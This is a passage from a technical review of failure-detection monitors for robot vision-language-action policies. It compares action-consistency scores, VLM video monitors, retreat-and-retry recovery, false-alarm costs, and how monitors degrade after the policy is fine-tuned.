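$$\hat{s}_t = \frac{1}{3n}\sum_{d=1}^{3} \frac{1}{v_d} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lvert p'_{k,d} - p_{k,d} \rvert, \qquad s_t = 0.9\, s_{t-1} + 0.1\, \hat{s}_t.$$

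Here $v_d$ is the distance that the new plan covers in direction $d$, with a minimum to keep the score from becoming very large when the robot is nearly still. Suppose the plans differ by 1 cm in one direction. That direction contributes 0.25 if the gripper is due to travel 4 cm, but 2.5 if it is making a fine adjustment of 4 mm.

The second formula smooths the score over time, because a policy may switch between two good grasps when nothing is wrong. A single jump to 2.5 raises the smoothed score by 0.25, while ten such readings in a row raise it to about 1.6. But smoothing delays the alarm. The check also requires overlapping plans, so it can't monitor a robot that carries out each chunk to the end.

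The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve in per cent for six real-robot tasks.

| Task | X-VLA, distance | X-VLA, consistency | X-VLA, both | π0.5, distance | π0.5, consistency | π0.5, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 83 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 95 | 81 |
| Drawer | 90 | 83 | 91 | 69 | 62 | 68 |
| Cups | 78 | 97 | 93 | 58 | 60 | 63 |
| Kitchen | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 99 | 74 |
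| Stack T | 97 | 98 | 98 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| Mixer | 98 | 97 | 97 | 77 | 85 | 79 |
| Mean | 91 | 95 | 94 | 72 | 83 | 77 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks. By this measure, though, action consistency alone has a higher mean than the combination with both policies, by six points with π0.5. Part of the gap comes from how they merge the two scores, using a simple rank-based rule that they don't consider optimal.

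The case for combining the two scores is stronger with fixed thresholds, where VLA-FAIL raises an alarm as soon as either score exceeds its threshold. The next table shows the share of π0.5's failures that each rule caught, with the false-positive rate in brackets. It omits Cups because the paper reports identical figures for both policies on that task, presumably by mistake.

| Task | Distance | Consistency | Either one |
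|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 3% (0%) | 82% (14%) | 82% (14%) |
| Drawer | 61% (12%) | 50% (25%) | 69% (33%) |
| Kitchen | 1% (5%) | 89% (7%) | 89% (12%) |
| Stack T | 53% (0%) | 35% (0%) | 66% (0%) |
| Mixer | 24% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 33% (0%) |
| Mean | 28% (3%) | 55% (9%) | 68% (12%) |

The combination catches 13 points more failures than consistency alone, with about three points more false alarms. All of the gain comes from three tasks. On the other two, the distance caught almost nothing, possibly because each threshold was set from only 20 successful rollouts, so one unusual success can push it far too high.

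These figures also give a rough idea of how much the two checks overlap. If their misses on Stack T were independent, both would miss 0.47 × 0.65, or 31%, of failures, and the combination would catch 69%. It caught 66%. On Mixer, the combination caught 33% of failures, compared with the 37% expected from independent misses, and on Drawer it caught 69%, compared with 81%. The two checks therefore tend to miss the same failures, but neither is redundant.

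On LIBERO-Plus with π0.5, adding the distance to the consistency check raised the average share of failures caught from 80% to 87%, but the share of alarms that were real fell from 72% to 62%. The X-VLA figures from that benchmark need checking. The paper reports that the distance alone caught every failure on the suite of ten long tasks, while the combination caught only 74%. A rule that raises an alarm on either score can't catch fewer failures than the distance alone if the distance threshold stays the same.

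The consistency check works best when the robot moves in rapid jerks, while the distance works best when the robot keeps repeating the same attempt or falls back on a default motion that doesn't fit the scene. Position readings are a third source of signals. RAPT, a detector designed for walking humanoids, predicts the next readings from earlier ones and the robot's actions, and treats a large error as a sign of trouble. Seligmann and colleagues adapted it to their arm, where it averaged 85% with X-VLA and 71% with π0.5, below VLA-FAIL both times.

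### A second model that watches the video

A robot that confidently puts a cup in the wrong place can pass all these checks, because its features, plans and position readings look normal. Recognising the mistake requires comparing the scene with the instruction, which a general VLM can do. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, pairs such a model with STAC, the original version of the disagreement check. STAC samples many action chunks at each query, measures how far their distribution has shifted since the last query, and adds up the shifts. The VLM receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons step by step, then outputs "ok" or "failure".

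Erratic movements can break things within moments, so STAC has to detect them fast. Stalling and drifting are less urgent, so the slower VLM can detect them. The table gives the share of failures caught, with the false-positive rate in brackets. The box task is simulated, and its failures are mostly erratic. The chair task uses a real robot, with ten successes and ten failures.

| Task | STAC | GPT-4o on video | Sentinel |
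|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 99% (6%) | 77% (9%) | 100% (13%) |
| Push a chair | 80% (10%) | 90% (0%) | 100% (10%) |

On the box task, the VLM mostly added false alarms and lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91%. It was far more useful in simulated tests where the robot moved smoothly but made no progress. STAC alone caught 44% of those failures, while Sentinel caught 93% with a false alarm rate seven percentage points higher. On the chair task, Sentinel and GPT-4o alone were both 95% accurate. Sentinel caught one more failure, raised one false alarm, and detected failures after 9.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.9 for GPT-4o.

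The VLM needed the video to tell successes from failures. When GPT-4o received only a single image on the box task, it classified every rollout as a failure.

Its main drawback was that an answer took 14 seconds on average, during which a robot that takes 50 actions a second carries out 700. The reported detection times probably leave out this wait, since the 12.9 seconds on the chair task is shorter than the average wait. Ma and colleagues also object that querying a large model at every step takes too much computation. Current models may well be faster and more accurate than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But on LIBERO-X the robot goes for the wrong object after about six seconds on average, so even an answer in five seconds would often come too late to prevent the mistake.

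### Shared sources of error

Action checks don't provide independent evidence about the scene, because the policy computes its actions from the same features. If the features contain no information about a glass, the plans can agree perfectly as the arm moves towards it. But an action check can make information in the features easier to read. Comparing two plans directly measures the policy's uncertainty about which action to take, which a small head may fail to detect among thousands of numbers. An action check can also recover information that a head loses by averaging the features.

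A separate VLM has its own features, so it could detect the glass, but it may share some of the policy's weaknesses. π0.5 was built on PaliGemma and X-VLA on Florence-2, and both of these VLMs, like GPT-4o, were trained on large collections of images and text. Objects that are rare or hard to recognise in such data, perhaps including transparent ones, could cause errors in both the policy and the monitor. If both use the same camera, anything that blocks its view hides the hazard from both. An extra camera that only the monitor uses would remove this problem, and it would help a small image encoder as much as a large VLM.

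How much a second model adds therefore depends on whether it misses the same failures as the first monitor. A feature head and a VLM that each catch 80% of failures would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if they missed the same failures. Sentinel's results don't settle this for VLAs because its tests used diffusion policies, which generate actions from noise much as π0 does but were not built on a pretrained VLM. The most useful figure would be the share of a feature head's missed failures that a VLM catches at a fixed false-positive rate, but none of these papers reports it.

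## After the alarm, and after the policy changes

Catching more failures helps only if the alarm leads to a useful response. The robot can stop, a person can take over, or a program can try to rescue the attempt. The value of an alarm depends on how often that response works and how much harm it does when the alarm is false.

### Backing up and trying again

Landeg and Tambe tested a rescue that needs no person and no retraining of the policy. Their method, Backtrack, works in four steps:

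1. At each query, a head on the frozen policy estimates the probability that the attempt will fail. It has 4 million parameters for SmolVLA and 17 million for π0.5 and π0-FAST, less than 1% of the policy in each case.
2. If the probability exceeds a threshold (0.90 to 0.99, depending on the policy), a controller overrides the policy.
3. The controller plays the arm's recent movements in reverse. It uses the movements that the arm actually made, because an arm that was pushing against a table did not move as commanded. The gripper's commands run backwards too, so backing up past a grasp reopens the gripper. With π0.5 the retreat lasts 50 steps. With the other two policies, it continues until the probability falls below a second, lower threshold, within set limits.
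4. The policy takes over again. The controller ignores the head for the next 50 steps and allows at most three retreats per attempt.

The retreat moves the arm but doesn't restore the scene, so a cup that has fallen over stays where it fell. A second try can still go better, since the policy samples new actions and starts from a slightly different position.

The table gives success rates in per cent without and with Backtrack, from 2,500 simulated attempts per suite. All attempts had twice the usual time limit, and retreats used up part of it.

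| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 84.6 → 89.8 | 94.7 → 94.5 | 92.7 → 94.0 | 61.0 → 68.4 | 83.3 → 86.7 |
| π0-FAST | 90.9 → 90.6 | 96.8 → 96.6 | 92.2 → 92.5 | 85.3 → 92.4 | 91.3 → 93.0 |
| π0.5 | 98.2 → 98.4 | 99.2 → 99.4 | 95.8 → 97.0 | 94.7 → 96.3 | 97.0 → 97.8 |

On LIBERO-10, Backtrack removed 19% of SmolVLA's failures, 30% of π0.5's and 48% of π0-FAST's. Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using three of the five random seeds on that suite. On the other two seeds, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST held up, but π0.5's was only 0.7 points.

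On MetaWorld, physically retreating to an earlier state raised SmolVLA's success rate by only 2.8 points, while resetting the simulated arm directly to that state raised it by 5.7. The reset is exact and takes no time, and it is unclear which of these advantages matters more.

### What false alarms cost

With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the alarm went off in 33.7% of attempts, although the policy alone fails in only 14.7%. So at least 19% of all attempts, more than half of those with an alarm, would have succeeded without the controller's interruption. Only 7.6% of attempts failed with Backtrack, so at least 60% of the unnecessarily interrupted attempts must still have succeeded, and in simulation an unnecessary retreat mostly wastes time.

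Even rare harm adds up when the policy is good. If Backtrack rescues a share $c$ of failures and spoils a share $b$ of successes, the success rate changes by

$$cF - bS,$$

where $F$ and $S$ are the original shares of failures and successes. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeds 124 times for every failure. Spoiling 1% of those successes would outweigh rescuing every failure.

The length of the retreat also matters. With π0.5 and a threshold of 0.90, a fixed 50-step retreat raised success on LIBERO-10 by 0.8 points, but the variable retreat of up to 150 steps lowered it by 1.9 points. Some of the other differences between settings look like noise. For π0-FAST, thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 gave gains of 7.1, 2.2 and 5.5 points, and there is no obvious reason for the middle threshold to do worst.

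LIBERO-10 supplied 56% of π0-FAST's failure frames in the training data, and LIBERO-Object only 7%. Landeg and Tambe corrected for this by sampling equally from all eight combinations of suite and outcome, which raised LIBERO-Object's share of the failure examples to 25%. But this only repeats the same few failures more often, so the head may still have learned little about how the policy fails on easy tasks.

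### Would any retreat have worked?

Landeg and Tambe did not compare Backtrack with retreats at random times, so their results don't show how much the head contributes. A good control would copy the alarm times from one rollout to another. This would keep the number and typical timing of the retreats but remove any connection to what the robot is doing.

The closest published test gives little support for elaborate triggers. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, ran a frozen π0.5 on four tasks from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. On a task with a hammer, they compared two triggers for the same scripted retreat. One detected when the arm stalled late in the attempt, and the other was a timer set to 1.2 times the duration by which three quarters of successful attempts had finished. Success rose by 14.9 points with the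 stall monitor and 15.3 with the timer. A learned correction instead of the retreat raised success by 13.5 points, and just pausing the arm changed it by less than two.

The stall monitor doesn't read the policy's features, so this doesn't test a feature head. The timer interrupts only attempts that are already late, so its interruptions aren't random. Backtrack's first alarms on LIBERO-10 came after about 170 to 230 steps on average, well before a lateness timer would go off on tasks whose demonstrations can last about 500 steps. It is still unknown whether those earlier alarms rescue more attempts.

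On the other three RoboTwin tasks, neither the retreat nor the learned correction produced a detectable gain. On one of them, the retreat turned more successes into failures than running the policy again would have.

Sheng and colleagues also show why counting rescued attempts is misleading. The learned correction turned 63.5% of failed hammer attempts into successes, but 43.2% of the failed attempts also succeeded when the policy ran again from the start in the same scene without the correction. π0.5 samples its actions, so the outcome can change by chance. A second run also turns some successes into failures, so a fair comparison uses the overall success rate, as Landeg and Tambe do.

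### When stopping is worth it

An alarm has to come early enough for the chosen response to work. On LIBERO-Goal with injected failures, *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) reports that a recovery method succeeded in 73.3% of attempts when it started on time and in 58.3% when it started 40 steps later.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how long a failing attempt can still be recovered. They saved the state of the simulator and the policy at every query, then restarted from each saved state several times. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 attempts on LIBERO-Plus. In 14 of those failures, the policy had, at one moment or more, an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding if it simply continued. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, sometimes releases its object, and backs off, raised the number of such failures to 34. In the other 32,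 no alarm would have helped much, however early, unless it triggered a better response.

They also calculated when it is worthwhile to stop the robot, reset the scene and start over. A correct alarm saves only the rest of an attempt that would have failed, while a false alarm adds a reset and a whole new attempt. Under their model, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successes. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual detection and timing metrics, but none of the 15 comparisons that weighed the savings from stopping against the extra work showed them to be better than never stopping.

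That model accounts for time and resets but not for damage. If stopping prevents the robot from breaking a glass or hitting someone, many more false alarms are acceptable. The calculation is therefore a reason not to stop a robot that is only hovering, but it is little help in judging a safety critic.

### Changing what the robot does

After a retreat, the policy that just failed has to try the task again. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restarted policies from states where an attempt had failed. On RoboTwin, policies completed the task from their own failure states 15 to 20% of the time, while other policies completed it from the same states 58 to 70% of the time. Part of this gap comes from selection, because each state was included only if its own policy had failed there. Still, the gap suggests that many failures need a different plan and not just another attempt.

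Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrate this kind of response with VLA-TuG. In one simulated attempt, the robot was about to put a bowl in the right-hand compartment of a drainer instead of the left. The alarm paused the policy, a hand-written rule moved the gripper to the left, and the policy then finished the task. On the real robot, the gripper was about to miss a mushroom, but moving the wrist camera towards it let the robot grasp it.

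These are only examples. The paper doesn't compare success rates with and without steering, which it describes as heuristic and not evaluated. Rules that depend on the type of failure would also be misapplied when VLA-TuG misidentifies the type, as it often does on new tasks.

*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured gain in task success from a method that has no alarm. At each query, a separate video model predicts how the task will progress if the policy continues, if the camera moves to a better view, or if a motion planner sends the arm back to the object. The robot then takes the most promising option. On five RoboTwin tasks with hidden or slipping objects, π0.5 succeeded in 13.3% of attempts alone, 21.7% with the best fixed repair and 30.0% with ForkCast. Comparing predicted outcomes helps show whether intervening would be better than continuing, which a failure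 score alone does not.

### Ending hopeless attempts in training

False alarms do less harm during training in simulation, where a reset takes no human effort. Huang and colleagues used ActProbe, their failure detector that takes planned actions as input, while fine-tuning GR00T with reinforcement learning on one LIBERO task involving a bottle of salad dressing. The policy receives a reward only if it completes the task, so a failing attempt that runs to the 240-step limit yields little information. ActProbe ended attempts it predicted would fail and started new ones. Training reached the default method's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps.

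Only part of the factor of 2.9 is due to ActProbe, because the faster version also starts a new attempt immediately after each success. In the default method, a simulated robot that finishes early waits for the end of the round. The factor also comes from a single task with three random seeds.

The main text says that this detector needed no additional training, but the appendix describes retraining it from scratch after every policy update. Each time, Huang and colleagues trained it on up to 400 recent attempts plus 200 older ones, kept so that there would always be enough failures, and reset the alarm threshold.

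### When the features move

A head that reads features depends even more on the exact version of the policy. Suppose a head computes a score by subtracting the second of two feature values from the first, and raises an alarm when the score is above 2.5. A failing scene with features (5, 1) scores 4, and a safe one with features (3, 2) scores 1.

Now an engineer fine-tunes the policy. If the update adds 3 to the first value in every scene, the scores become 7 and 4. Both trigger the alarm, but raising the threshold fixes this. If the update instead swaps the two values, the scores become −4 and −1. The features contain the same information as before, but the head now ranks the safe scene as more dangerous, and only retraining can fix that.

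No published test seems to have run an old head on an updated version of the same policy, so it is unknown how far ordinary fine-tuning moves the features. Fine-tuning would probably reduce the head's accuracy less than switching from π0 to π0.5, which were trained separately. After that switch, the alarms from *SAFE*'s head were no more accurate than guessing.

Monitors that use only images and planned actions avoid this problem. *ReAP* (2026) describes one that worked on a different policy without retraining, though less accurately.

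### When the failures change

A monitor can get worse as the policy improves, even if it never reads the policy's features. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, studied a simulated arm that places a cube in a tray. A frozen VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, classified each attempt as a success or failure from a final image taken by a low camera in front of the tray. In one common failure, which they call a hover, the gripper still holds the cube above the tray's floor.

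The policy was a scripted controller with adjustable settings, such as the height at which it releases the cube. In each round, the training program ran 100 attempts, kept those the simulator confirmed as successes, and fitted the settings to them. Training did not use the VLM's answers. As a control, another version of the program fitted the settings to all attempts. The table gives percentages averaged over 20 random seeds.

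| | Untrained | Fitted to all attempts | Fitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8 | 66.7 | 97.0 |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9 | 17.6 | 1.8 |
| Hovers that the VLM misses | 31.1 | 41.4 | 50.0 |
| Hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3 | 45.7 | 52.6 |
| Missed hovers, as a share of all attempts | 5.0 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

Training made the whole system safer, since undetected hovers became much rarer. But the monitor missed half of the hovers that still occurred, up from less than a third before training.

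The tray's rim explains most of the change. When the cube is below the rim, the camera can't see the gap beneath the cube. In a separate test, the VLM missed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. The VLM's miss rate at each height hardly changed after the policy was trained. Applying the miss rates for the untrained policy to the trained policy's mix of heights gives an expected overall miss rate of 48%, close to the observed 49%.

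The control shows that better performance isn't the only cause of the higher miss rate. Fitting the settings to all attempts left the success rate unchanged but still raised the miss rate by 10 points, more than half of the total increase. The controller also uses the same height setting whether or not it releases the cube, so learning to release lower makes the remaining hovers lower too. A neural policy may not link release and hover heights in this way. The main result covers one task, one camera and one VLM, and the trained policy left only 175 hovers to analyse.

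The effect is therefore untested in feature heads, but the same mechanism could easily apply to them. If fine-tuning teaches a policy not to freeze, a head that mostly learned to recognise freezing will miss a larger share of the remaining failures. Fewer failures also make false alarms harder to justify. In the *RESCUE* cost model, the acceptable false-alarm rate is roughly proportional to the ratio of failures to successes. If failures drop from 14% to 3% of attempts, that rate falls to about a fifth of its previous value.

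### What retraining needs

Retraining the head itself is fast. VLA-TuG trains in 6.8 seconds and resets its threshold in under two milliseconds, so Podolinsky and colleagues conclude that engineers can retrain it whenever the policy or the tasks change.

Finding new failures is the slow part. Collecting 100 of them takes about 250 attempts if the policy fails 40% of the time, 2,000 if it fails 5% of the time, and 10,000 if it fails 1% of the time. If each attempt takes a minute on a real robot, that is about four hours, 33 hours or a week of continuous operation. Landeg and Tambe needed 14,000 simulated attempts to get 676 failures from π0.5.

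Old recordings can help when a policy update changes the features. An engineer can run the saved images through the updated policy to get new features, then train the head on them with the old outcomes as labels. But this adds no examples of the new kinds of failure, and the old recordings may mostly show mistakes that the policy no longer makes. The 200 older attempts that Huang and colleagues kept have the same weakness.

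When a monitor stops the robot or makes it back up, nobody can tell whether the original attempt would have failed. False alarms then look the same as correct ones, so these attempts can't provide reliable labels for training the monitor. Getting reliable labels requires letting the robot continue after some alarms. That is fine in simulation or when an arm is hovering over a bowl, but not when the robot might injure a person's hand.
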